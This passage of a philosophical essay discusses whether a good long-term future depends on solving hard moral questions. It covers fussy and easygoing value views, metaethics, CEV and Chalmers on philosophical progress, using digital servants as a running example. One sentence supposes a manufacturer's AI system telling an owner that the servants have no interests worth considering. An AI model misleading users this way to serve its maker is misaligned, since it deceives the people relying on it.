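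Another weakness is that the model's lowest possible value is 0, so it cannot represent a future worse than extinction, such as one in which people spread suffering across the galaxy. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader asked Moorhouse why the essays assume that the future will be good by default. He answered that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they did not think such futures were very unlikely or safe to ignore. MacAskill writes that he expects missed opportunities to be more common than the creation of bad things, and that suffering should get perhaps four to ten times the weight of happiness.

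Including negative futures would make the answers matter more, since the gap between the best and worst outcomes would be wider. It would also weaken the case for simply expanding humanity's power and reach, because a society with the wrong answers would do more harm if it controlled more of the universe.

### Fussy and easygoing views

Whether value multiplies is itself a moral question, so the toy model cannot settle how easily value is lost. In a separate argument, Moorhouse and MacAskill classify the possible ways of valuing futures as "fussy" or "easygoing". They imagine that humanity survives and that people try no harder than today to bring about the best outcome. A moral view is fussy if the chance of a future that is mostly great by that view's standards is then less than about 1 percent. By this definition, the toy model is fussy with five factors but not with three.

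A view is unbounded if it sets no limit on how much value a world could contain. The main example is total utilitarianism, on which twice the resources, equally well used, produce twice the value. People could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. If they built an ideal society across the whole Milky Way but left the rest unused, they would on this view achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

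People would have to use the galaxies well as well as reach them all. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources are probably far better than nearly all the others. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's joy, though they doubt he meant it. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is thin evidence about what minds very unlike ours could feel. But if a few uses are even several times better than the usual ones, a utilitarian would need most of the universe's resources to go to those few.

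Total utilitarians must rank a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to our solar system. Many people reject this and conclude that value must have an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views with such a limit would also be fussy, though one would expect them to be easygoing.

If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity can change the total only slightly, because the universe is so large and probably contains so many other civilisations. Over such a small range, a curve that eventually levels off is nearly a straight line, just as a millionaire's second extra pound is worth almost as much to her as the first. People who hold this view should therefore agree with total utilitarians in practice.

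The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. Then it matters how we combine good things with bad. Suppose one unit is the good in a common-sense utopia, and x units are worth x/(1 + x), so that one unit is worth 1/2 and no amount is worth more than 1. Bad things follow the same formula with a minus sign. One future has ten units of good and one of bad, and a second has five units of good and nothing bad. If we value the good and the bad separately and then add, the first future is worth 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, and the second is worth 5/6, or about 0.83. If we subtract the bad from the good before valuing the result, the first future has nine units and is worth 0.9, which makes it better than the second.

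Valuing good and bad things separately makes people extremely fussy about the bad ones. If a civilisation spans 10²² stars and devotes all but one of them to good ends, the good is worth almost 1, but the one star's worth of bad subtracts a half. The total is just under a half, so the future narrowly misses being mostly great.

Subtracting first does give an easygoing view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. On this view, if a million galaxies of misery were exactly offset by galaxies of happiness, leaving the whole no better than extinction, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the future mostly great. If there is no comparable limit on how bad things can get, even a small risk of a terrible future could also make extinction preferable. And anyone who cares only about the difference humanity makes may choose an option that lowers the universe's chance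 of reaching some levels of value without raising its chance of reaching any other.

In the forum discussion, a reader, OscarD, proposed multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. One more happy star system would then barely change the value of a huge mixed civilisation. MacAskill agreed this was neat and said the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view. But he thought it shared the other problems, including a tendency to favour extinction, and OscarD accepted that these were important weaknesses.

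This survey is less decisive than it may appear. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject easygoing views for their odd implications, but the gamble that total utilitarians must endorse is at least as odd, and the impossibility theorems in population ethics suggest that every view will have some odd implication. They also consider only views on which any two futures can be compared, which they call a very substantive assumption. Someone who thinks that a world of contemplation and a world of adventure are both excellent, but that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal, may not be able to say what fraction of the best future either one achieves.

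### Uncertainty between moral views

People who are unsure whether value has a limit might hope to average the values that different views give. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides her confidence equally between three utilitarian views. On the unbounded view, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best future. On the other two, which share an upper limit but differ over how bad things can get, it is worth 0.8. The average is about 0.53, which would make common-sense utopia a mostly-great future.

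Averaging in this way assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important on every view. In the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, someone who learned this would have to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in decisions about options of a fixed size. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that absurd, because learning that more is at stake should not make the unbounded view irrelevant.

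They compare two other methods by applying both to a choice between a safe option and an ambitious one. The safe option offers a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia, with a 5 percent chance each of extinction and eutopia, their term for a near-best future. The ambitious option offers a 70 percent chance of eutopia, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. If they rescale the views so that each has the same spread of value over a range of possible outcomes, the safe option is slightly better. If they instead build a common scale from outcomes on which pairs of views seem to agree, the ambitious option is far better. On both methods, more is at stake on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones, so a person who is uncertain between the views should be fairly fussy. But they decline to draw strong conclusions because the subject is so difficult.

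There is also an argument for giving the unbounded view very little influence. Someone who did not yet know whether her universe was small or vast might agree to give up her unbounded values' influence in small universes in return for more influence in vast ones. Our universe would be one of the small ones. Dai had already suggested that a total utilitarian might behave as though they had made such a deal, though he recognised that many would not accept it. If they did accept it, the loss of most of our galaxies would matter much less to decisions here, and mistakes about larger universes would matter more.

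### Whether a free and peaceful society is good enough

Many people will feel that an abundant, free and peaceful society is good enough, whatever fraction of the best future's value it achieves. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this view "easygoing liberalism" and suggest that people who hold it may be misjudging how they would feel later. People often believe that one more improvement would make their lives nearly ideal, then raise their standards once they have it. The inhabitants of a common-sense utopia might also come to see how much better things could be. This argument is weak against someone who has considered the larger possibilities and still does not think that a good world on one planet loses much by not filling the galaxy.

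Moorhouse warns against taking the fractions as a measure of how bleak a future would be. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he writes that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could still be wildly better than today's world, and that all the joy and freedom in it would be real. Another reader there accepted that near-best futures are a narrow target but questioned whether to aim at one. Since the essays suggest that people will probably miss it, the reader preferred to improve society's ability to move reliably towards better conditions, even if it never reaches the best. This approach still requires some way of telling which changes are improvements.

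Easygoing liberals, like anyone who aims for a pretty good future, still need some of the answers, because common-sense utopia by definition contains very little suffering among animals and digital minds. But they could leave population ethics and acausal trade unresolved without giving up anything they care about.

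## What it means to answer a moral question correctly

Suppose a company sells digital servants that are conscious, enjoy housework more than anything else, and would turn down freedom if their owners offered it. The designers gave them these desires because contented servants sell better. Someone who cares only about how minds feel will probably think the owners do nothing wrong. Someone who believes nobody may own a being with moral status will think the company has brought back slavery and made it worse by removing the slaves' wish to escape.

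Dai's argument requires that people can be mistaken about questions like this one. But philosophers disagree about what makes a moral claim correct, and on some views it is hard to see what a mistake would be.

### Six views of what people could get wrong

In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014), Dai lists six views he finds plausible and declines to choose among them. Each view allows for different mistakes about the servants.

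- There are facts about what everyone should value, and most species that build great civilisations discover them and come to share similar preferences. People would go wrong if they locked in a policy on the servants before they found the facts, or if they built a powerful AI system that was one of the rare exceptions.
- There are such facts, and most intelligent beings can discover them and feel moved by them, but other parts of their minds want other things. People could then fail in a further way, by learning that it is wrong to keep the servants and keeping them anyway.
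- There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about how to turn a jumble of emotions, drives and intuitions into consistent preferences. An owner could do this badly. Dai says in the comments that she might even reach a stable reflective equilibrium and still have the wrong values for her.
- There are no facts about the right way to do this either, but each person's reflection leads to one destination. An owner is mistaken if she acts on an opinion about the servants that she would abandon after reflecting.
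- Reflection can take the same person to very different destinations, depending on the order in which she meets the arguments or whether she had a cup of coffee first. There are still facts about rationality, so she can pursue her aims badly, but there may be no fact about what her real aims are.
- There are no facts even about rationality. For example, no decision theory does better than all the others in every situation, and people have no agreed way to pick a winner. An owner can be wrong about whether her servant is in pain, but no fact about what is rational tells her what to do about it.

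Dai calls only the last two views "anti-realist", but the last four all deny that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. One commenter complained that he had picked six possibilities out of countless others. Another, who had professional training in the subject, could not think of any others that were significantly different from the six.

The weak claim is easiest to defend on the first four views, because each gives people a standard that their decision about the servants could fail to meet. On the last two, most of the mistakes people can make are factual, but that still leaves a good deal to get wrong, such as whether the servants are really content.

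### If there is a moral fact about the servants

If realists are right, the owners may be doing wrong even though the servants approve. Some realists also hold that moral facts exist in addition to the natural world, a view that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes in *The despair of normative realism bot*. On this view, an engineer could know everything about how a servant works and what it feels, and still not know whether its owner wrongs it. A civilisation with a trillion contented servants might be a moral catastrophe even if nobody ever complains.

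Realism therefore gives the weak claim its simplest form. It also makes the answers harder to find, because it is unclear how anyone could detect a moral fact of this kind. Evolutionary theory makes this worry more serious.

### Evolution and the starting points of reflection

Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone once gave you a pill that causes this belief. The trees might still be native to Australia, but you no longer have a good reason to think so. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) uses this example, inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce, to explain evolutionary debunking arguments. Natural selection shaped our values by favouring whatever helps creatures leave descendants. If it does this regardless of what is morally true, we are in much the same position as the person who took the pill.

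In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Sharon Street (2006) asks realists to explain how evolution's influence on our values relates to the moral truth. If the two are unrelated, our values would be anywhere near correct only by a remarkable coincidence. Street compares this to trying to reach Bermuda by letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Realists could reply that evolution favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths, but then they have to explain why grasping them would have helped anyone to reproduce. Parents who care about their children leave more descendants whether or not it is true that parents ought to care.

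This matters for reflection because people test their moral judgements against other moral judgements. If evolution distorted all of them in the same direction, making them consistent would not remove the distortion. Dale and Saad suggest that people might turn out to be biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation that were open to our ancestors, rather than because digital minds matter less. An owner who learned this should be less confident that her servant is mere equipment. She should also be wary of her sympathy for it if that sympathy comes from an instinct for reading human faces and the designers gave the servant a friendly face.

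Many debunking arguments target only some of our values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone's good. Someone who accepts their argument can use the remaining values to correct the others. The most ambitious arguments target all our values, which leaves nothing to correct them with. Dale and Saad point out that people could not escape this problem by telling an AI system to follow whatever moral theory is true, because that decision is itself a moral judgement. But they say these arguments are arguably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject one argument than to give up so many beliefs.

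Realists have several replies to Street. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts are flawed, so the idea is less implausible than most people assume. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can escape the dilemma whether a particular normative claim is true or false. He concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge. Even if he is right, those worries remain, and his argument doesn't help an owner find out whether she wrongs her servant.

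A Harvard course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), describes another common reply. If Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, and it seems crazy to say that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. This reply challenges Street's argument, but it doesn't explain how evolution could have given us reliable moral judgement.

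If the most ambitious debunking argument succeeded, the stakes would be as high as Dai thinks, but trying to find the answers would be pointless. The narrower arguments help his case because they give reason to think that people may be wrong about things that seem obvious to them, and they provide one way to work out which convictions to doubt.

### Idealised values

Street herself concludes that we should give up realism. Our attitudes determine the rules of etiquette, so nobody worries that evolution has kept us from knowing them. If morality depends on our attitudes in a similar way, it is no coincidence that we know something about it.

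The simplest theory of this kind makes an action right whenever people approve of it, so owners who approved of keeping servants could never be mistaken. Many philosophers therefore appeal to idealised values, or to an ideal advisor, roughly the person you would be if you knew everything relevant and reasoned well. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) defines a general version, on which something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. The "because" separates this view from realism. A realist can hope that an ideal advisor would discover what is valuable, but on this view the advisor's attitudes make it valuable.

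This leaves room for many familiar mistakes. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a man wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no feelings, and he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. In another, a woman is passionate about a cause only because she wants to impress a friend, and she would reject the feeling if she understood its source. A servant's owner could make either kind of mistake. She might not know that its cheerful manner hides distress, or she might think slavery acceptable only because all her neighbours own servants.

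The view also raises the question of whose idealised values count, which doesn't arise for realists. The servant might still want to serve after any amount of reflection. Serving would then be good relative to the servant's values, but the arrangement could be appalling relative to those of a reflective owner.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) sets out the best-known plan to put idealised values into practice. He starts with a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. A friend who hands over box A has not really helped him. Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent AI should likewise work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that instead of what people currently ask for.

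Yudkowsky asks what people would wish if they "knew more" and "thought faster", which covers cases like the diamond. They would also be "more the people we wished we were", so if Fred wants to kill a man out of hatred but thinks hatred is never a reason to kill, the system would discount the desire. They would have "grown up farther together", because people develop their values in one another's company. The system would act where their extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they diverge. It would count only those of Fred's desires that he would want counted. It could also rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people would wish that. Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a way of asking humanity which solution it wants, not as the solution itself.

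Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, as when an owner would free her servant in some possible futures and keep it in others. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would want the servant free while she owned it but want it back once she let it go. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to her as she is now. When spread and muddle are too great, the system should not guess. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to require much less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about, though soon after drafting this rule he began to doubt that it belonged in the starting procedure.

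Yudkowsky's procedure weighs how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak and muddled preference among 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10 percent. If most people would mildly prefer to keep their servants and a minority would be horrified, the minority could prevail. The servants have no say, because the procedure extrapolates only the wishes of humans. Their interests count only if humans would want them to count.

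Yudkowsky allowed for the possibility that there is a moral truth. He doubted that any moral argument is so self-evident that every open-minded person would have to accept it, but if one is, the extrapolated people would accept it too. The procedure would find only moral truths that humans could reach by reflection. If evolution left us unable to see why owning the servants is wrong, the extrapolated people would not see it either, and the procedure would carry that mistake into the future.

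### Choosing how to idealise

Yudkowsky himself noted that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each correct by its own standards. Carlsmith sees this as a problem with the whole idea of idealised values. If a person's values are defined as whatever the right process produces, then finding her true values can't be what makes the process right, and something else has to distinguish it from brainwashing.

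Carlsmith asks what a fully informed version of himself would be like, and concludes that it would need a brain the size of a galaxy. This being, which he calls galaxy Joe, wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that are probably not conscious. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, but it cannot explain why in terms he understands. He does not know whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has lost touch with everything he cares about. More ordinary cases raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel containing no falsehoods turns nearly every altruist who reads it into an egoist. An altruist has to decide whether her ideal self would have read it.

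Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the right process. One is to choose the process that gives a person all the facts, whatever she thinks of that process. This would correct mistakes like the one about the robot puppy, but if facts alone cannot tell her what to want, having all of them won't settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. The result may also depend on the order in which she learns the facts, even if she ends up with the same information. An owner who lives with a servant for years before reading the memoirs of escaped slaves might come to believe that respecting the servant means respecting its wish to serve. If she reads the memoirs first, she might see its contentment as the worst part of the crime.

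The right process of reflection might instead be the one she favours. But she may be undecided about this too, and if she isn't, it is unclear why her opinions about how to reflect should overrule all her others. If she learns that her favourite method would make her give up something she loves, she can reasonably take that as a reason to doubt the method.

Finally, it might be the process she would favour after idealisation. This is circular unless she already knows how to idealise. It also isn't enough that she would approve of the process after going through it, since a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could look back on the brainwashing as enlightenment. Carlsmith finds that he can always add another layer of checking. Even if ten copies of him think for a thousand years, and another ten spend a thousand years on each step of their reasoning, he still wonders whether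 he should have used a hundred.

Debunking arguments also still apply if morality depends on our attitudes. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but who would give up this belief after fully informed reflection because of certain facts about evolution. If her reflective attitudes determine what is right, evidence for those facts is evidence against her belief. They add that the theory that morality depends on our attitudes is itself a claim about something independent of our attitudes, so evolution might have misled us about that too.

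Carlsmith does not conclude that idealisation is useless. Perhaps most reasonable procedures would lead a person to similar values. Even if they don't, he is confident that none of his plausible idealised selves would devote the world's resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him. In the discussion under the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested idealising in small steps, with a slightly wiser version of you approving the next improvement. Carlsmith thought this was a reasonable version to defer to, though Christiano warned that even apparently simple steps depend on values. If all the small steps led to freeing the servants, an owner could see a good reason to free hers without a complete theory of idealisation.

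### Anti-realism without a privileged procedure

Someone who rejects realism and doubts that any one procedure reveals her true values needs another way to decide what to do about the servants. Carlsmith answers that people partly create their values by choosing them. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self, because what he would value under certain conditions is another fact about him, and he has to choose how to respond to it.

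Lukas Gloor, who defends anti-realism, takes a similar view in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* (2022). He thinks we partly discover our idealised values and partly create them. He imagines a person who can reflect for as long as she likes in a comfortable retreat, with simulations and a superintelligent advisor. She still has to decide how to begin. If she reflects alone, loneliness may distort her judgement, but if she invites people she loves, she may adopt their values out of sympathy. She also has to decide what to read first and whether to enhance her mind. Gloor argues that if she is competent to make these choices before she reflects, she may also be competent to form some moral convictions before she reflects. An owner who decides today to have no part in slavery, whatever the servants want, is not necessarily cutting short an inquiry that would have led her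 to the answer.

Gloor distinguishes being uncertain about a question that has an answer from being undecided between incompatible ways of reasoning. An owner who doesn't know whether her servant feels pain is uncertain, and more evidence could help her. She may also be unable to decide whether a desire that designers installed can amount to consent. If one way of reasoning implies that it can and another implies that it can't, and nothing makes either one correct, she is undecided. More research might show her what each involves, but she would still have to choose between them. Gloor suspects that Dai overestimates the difficulty of metaphilosophy because he mistakes indecision for uncertainty.

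The distinction is useful but hard to apply. Gloor accepts that the two states can feel the same, and a person can't tell which one she is in without a view about whether the question has an answer. Gloor has such a view, because he thinks realism is probably false. He also argues, in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, that nobody can consistently be uncertain about morality and confident that realism is true. But Dai takes all six of his alternatives seriously, so he can't yet rule out that he is uncertain about something real. If he wrongly treated the question as a matter of choice, he might stop looking for an answer he could have found.

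### Whether there is anything to solve without moral truth

If there is no moral truth, one might think that people can't get the future wrong, because whatever they come to value will be right by their own standards. This objection is strongest if something as trivial as a cup of coffee can change where someone's reflection leads. If a century of reflection could as easily have ended somewhere else, it is unclear what people gain by waiting for it to finish.

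But an anti-realist owner can fail by standards she accepts. She may be wrong about what her servant feels, hold contradictory views about its consent, or believe the manufacturer's AI system when it tells her that the servants have no interests worth considering. If she later helps lock in the servants' legal status, she may make permanent a decision she would have been ashamed of a week later. None of these failures requires a moral truth independent of what anyone thinks.

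She also can't avoid choosing how to reason. She might leave the question of the servants to a majority vote, a church or an AI system, and Carlsmith agrees that people can choose to defer. But if she defers, she is choosing to rely on how the voters, the church or the system will reason. Gloor would like the advisor in his imagined retreat to be neutral about values, but he admits that it must already have some philosophical commitments, since nobody can do philosophy without a method. If people build such a system without considering its method, the method will come from its designers or its training data, and no deeper moral truth will correct the result.

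Anti-realism changes the case for metaphilosophy. Estimates of how much value the future could lose become relative to someone's values, and two people could disagree about them without either being mistaken. A theory of philosophical reasoning could describe the available ways of reasoning and where each leads, but it might not be able to identify the correct one. This is enough to support the weak claim. It supports the middle claim only if people need a trustworthy method to avoid choices they would reject by their own standards. The strong claim becomes harder to defend if the theory would leave the most important choice to them.

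### Whether moral truth would move anyone

A critic might accept that there are moral truths but deny that knowing them would make any difference. Internalists hold that anyone who recognises a moral truth is at least somewhat motivated to act on it, while externalists think that someone could recognise it and not care. Dai's first two alternatives are more hopeful on this point, because both assume that most intelligent beings can find moral facts motivating. In the discussion under *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Yudkowsky rejected the idea of a fact that would motivate every possible mind. He thinks that people who believe in such facts mistake a fact's effect on them for a property of the fact. If he is right, an AI system could know that the owners wrong their servants and still go on helping to make more servants.

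This is a good objection to the view that superintelligent systems will behave well simply because they will discover what is right. It counts much less against the weak claim. Doctors who want to cure a disease need to know what causes it, even though that knowledge wouldn't motivate someone who didn't care about the patients. Similarly, owners who want to treat their servants well need to know whether owning them is wrong.

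The way people reflect may affect how much they care. In the discussion under *On the limits of idealized values*, Dai asked whether an idealised self should live in a world where people still use morality to compete for status. Removing this competition might let people reason more honestly, but Gloor suggests that competition may also keep them from adopting values they lack the motivation to live by. For example, people who considered the servants for a thousand years in a peaceful retreat might conclude that they must free them all, but still want servants to do the housework when they returned home.

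## How hard philosophical questions are

Philosophers disagree about whether an owner wrongs her digital servant. Such disagreement is the most obvious evidence for Dai's second premise, that the questions a good future depends on are hard for us. But philosophers may also disagree because they mean different things by the same words, or because some of them have found the answer and failed to convince the rest.

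### What philosophers believe

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) describes two surveys of philosophers. In November 2009, Bourget and Chalmers sent 30 questions to the members of 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 931 people (about 47 percent) replied. In October 2020, they invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world to answer up to 100 questions, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed the survey. Most respondents worked in the English-language analytic tradition, so the results are weak evidence of what philosophers outside it think.

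One question was about ethical theory. Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes, deontologists think some actions are wrong even when they have the best outcomes, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. In 2020, 37 percent of respondents accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32 percent deontology and 31 percent consequentialism, and some chose more than one. Respondents agreed more on metaethics, where 62 percent favoured moral realism and 26 percent anti-realism.

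Bourget and Chalmers also asked about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. You can take just a closed box, or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, whatever the closed box contains, but people who take only the closed box nearly always leave with $1 million. Among philosophers who knew the problem well enough to answer, 39 percent would take both boxes, 31 percent would take one, and 30 percent gave some other answer. People who disagree about Newcomb's problem would probably also disagree about acausal trade, since both disputes are about whether it matters what a choice is evidence of.

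Philosophers are no closer to agreement about digital minds. Of those who answered, 39 percent accepted that some future AI systems will be conscious and 27 percent rejected it. About 28 percent thought that a person would survive having her brain replaced by a digital emulation, while 54 percent thought she would die.

They agree more about some practical questions than about the theories behind them. 82 percent thought abortion in the first trimester permissible, and 75 percent thought capital punishment wrong. This helps Dai's critics a little, because it suggests that people can agree on what to do before they agree on why. But the agreement may partly reflect the shared politics of academics. It also doesn't extend to eating meat, which 48 percent thought permissible in ordinary circumstances and 45 percent thought wrong.

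### How views changed between 2009 and 2020

To compare the two surveys, Bourget and Chalmers used only the 648 respondents in 2020 who worked at departments like those in the first survey. They counted as "other" anyone who skipped a question, didn't know the issue or chose several answers, so these figures differ from the ones above.

| Question | Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative ethics | Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% |
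| | Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| | Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| | Other | 32.3% | 38.0% |
| Metaethics | Moral realism | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| | Moral anti-realism | 27.7% | 25.8% |
| | Other | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| Newcomb's problem | One box | 21.3% | 20.1% |
| | Two boxes | 31.4% | 31.2% |
| | Other | 47.3% | 48.7% |

If acceptance of moral realism kept rising by 3.5 percentage points every 11 years, 95 percent of philosophers would accept it in about 110 years. There is no reason to expect such steady movement, and the trend might not be towards the truth. In normative ethics, philosophers moved away from two of the three main theories without moving towards the third.

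Bourget and Chalmers measured the swing towards an answer as the change in its support relative to the average for all the listed answers to the same question. The largest swing on any of the 30 questions was 7.5 points, away from the view that what counts as knowing something is the same in every context. Among people who took part in both surveys, most swings were under 2 points. These are net figures, so changes of mind in opposite directions could cancel out. But Bourget and Chalmers take them as support for the common impression that philosophers seldom change their views. Where a department's views shifted but those of its longer-serving members did not, much of the shift seems to come from younger colleagues.

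Specialists can differ from other philosophers on questions in their field, but the survey can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of who becomes an expert. Among decision theorists who chose an answer to Newcomb's problem, 23 percent would take one box, compared with 46 percent of other philosophers, perhaps because studying the problem leads people to the right answer. In the philosophy of religion, 78 percent of specialists believe in God, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers, and many of those specialists probably chose the subject because they were already religious.

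### Chalmers's comparison with the sciences

Researchers in every field disagree about whatever they are currently working on, so disagreement at a single point in time doesn't show that progress is slow. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers therefore looks at how agreement changes over time. He thinks philosophy has obviously made some progress and asks why it hasn't made more.

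Chalmers's standard is collective convergence to the truth. Philosophers converge on an answer if they agree on it more at the end of a period than at the start. One measure of agreement he suggests is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is how often respondents disagree with each other and Dₑ is how often they would disagree by chance. It equals 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Convergence is "large" if it matches what mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists achieved on the big questions of their own fields over the same period. Chalmers claims that philosophers have not converged this much on the truth about their big questions, such as how the mind relates to the body, whether we have free will and what the basic principles of morality are.

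He argues for this from two premises:

1. Philosophers have not largely converged on any answers to the big questions, true or false.
2. If they have not largely converged on any answers, they have not largely converged on the true ones.

The second premise could be false, even though it looks like a matter of logic, because it measures philosophy against the sciences. If scientists had mostly converged on errors, philosophers might match them with even a slight movement towards the truth. Chalmers thinks such widespread scientific error is implausible, and the fact that antibiotics and aircraft work is evidence against it.

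The best historical evidence for the first premise would be surveys of every field from 1809 and 1909. Lacking these, Chalmers compares the 23 problems that the mathematician David Hilbert posed in 1900 with those in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven. Philosophers haven't reached universal agreement on any of Russell's, and have come close on almost none. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Hilbert was setting tasks for researchers while Russell was introducing readers to puzzles that were already centuries old. But it would be hard to list big philosophical questions from 1900 on which philosophers have done as well as the mathematicians.

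### Why philosophical arguments don't settle disputes

Chalmers's immediate explanation is that an opponent can nearly always deny a premise of a philosophical argument without giving up much else. Mathematicians start from axioms that nearly everyone accepts, and scientists start from observations that others can repeat. Suppose a critic of the company that sells digital servants argues that nobody may own the servants, because they have moral status and nobody may own a being with moral status. The company's lawyer can reply that ownership is wrong only when the being would prefer to be free. The critic may find this repugnant, but the lawyer has not contradicted herself or ignored any evidence.

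Such exchanges are still useful. The lawyer now has to say whether it matters that the company installed the preference, and her defence may become more careful as a result. Chalmers says that arguments typically lead to this kind of "sophisticated disagreement", in which better versions of a view replace crude ones.

Philosophers are best at showing that specific theories are wrong. The standard example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose you look at a clock at three o'clock and it shows the right time, but only because it stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Your belief that it is three o'clock is true and you have good reason for it, but you don't seem to know the time. Edmund Gettier published cases of this type in 1963, and Chalmers cites the theory's rejection as an example of large convergence. But in the 2020 survey, which Chalmers helped to run, 24 percent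 of those who answered still accepted or leaned towards the theory.

### Pessimists and optimists about progress

Peter van Inwagen, whom Chalmers quotes at length, thinks philosophical disagreement is "pervasive and irresoluble". He concedes that physicists disagree at the frontier of their subject, but says they also have a large body of settled theory, while philosophy has almost none. Eric Dietrich goes further and defends the claim in his title, *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*.

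In *The Fundamental Problem of Philosophy*, Persson gives a reason to expect the situation to last. Other researchers can leave their most basic assumptions to philosophers, but philosophers can't leave theirs to anyone else. If they keep asking what supports each premise in an argument, they eventually reach one that has no support. Persson accepts that philosophers draw ever finer distinctions, but doubts that this brings them closer to the truth. Measuring a table more precisely narrows down its length, whereas splitting a theory into six precise versions leaves philosophers with six theories to choose between, and their shared intuitions may be too coarse to decide between them.

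Most philosophers are less pessimistic about their subject. In the 2020 survey, only 4 percent said philosophy had made no progress, while 47 percent said it had made a little and 42 percent a lot. They have an obvious interest in thinking so, but some kinds of progress are hard to deny. Timothy Williamson, who thinks philosophy resembles other sciences, has said that philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964. Chalmers agrees, but says they mainly learned about smaller questions and how arguments bear on one another. Daniel Stoljar defends what he calls a reasonable optimism in *Philosophical Progress* (2017). Chalmers describes Stoljar and other optimists as arguing that there is some progress, which is compatible with much less progress than in science.

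Another way to be optimistic is to stop measuring progress by agreement. Finnur Dellsén has argued that scientific progress consists in better understanding, and one could say the same of philosophy. Many philosophers would welcome this, since 56 percent of respondents in 2020 named understanding as one of the most important aims of philosophy and 42 percent named truth or knowledge. In *The unexamined philosophy is not worth doing*, Shan (2022) argues that philosophers can do without a concept of progress and should instead explain what makes a piece of philosophy successful. He also describes Helen Beebee's proposal that philosophers should aim for positions that can withstand examination rather than for knowledge.

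These proposals may be right about what makes philosophy worth doing, but they are of limited use to a government that must decide whether digital minds can vote. Better understanding would help it avoid theories that have already failed and notice considerations it had missed. It would still have to choose among several positions that had all withstood examination, and some might lead to disaster.

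### Whether solved problems leave philosophy

Philosophers often reply that their record looks bad because they don't get credit for their successes. Physics was once part of philosophy, and psychology, economics, linguistics and much of logic separated from it later. When people find a reliable way to answer a philosophical question, they tend to found a new discipline and stop calling the question philosophical. In Persson's account, the questions left in philosophy are the ones that still have no agreed method for answering them.

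Chalmers accepts much of this but thinks it explains too little. The new disciplines often left the biggest questions unresolved. Psychologists have learned a lot about perception and memory but haven't settled how the mind relates to the body, and linguists haven't settled the deepest questions about meaning. Chalmers thinks that since 1809, by which time physics had separated from philosophy, new disciplines have resolved too few questions to bring philosophy's record close to that of the sciences. The reply also doesn't explain why people found methods for answering some questions and not others, unless it was luck.

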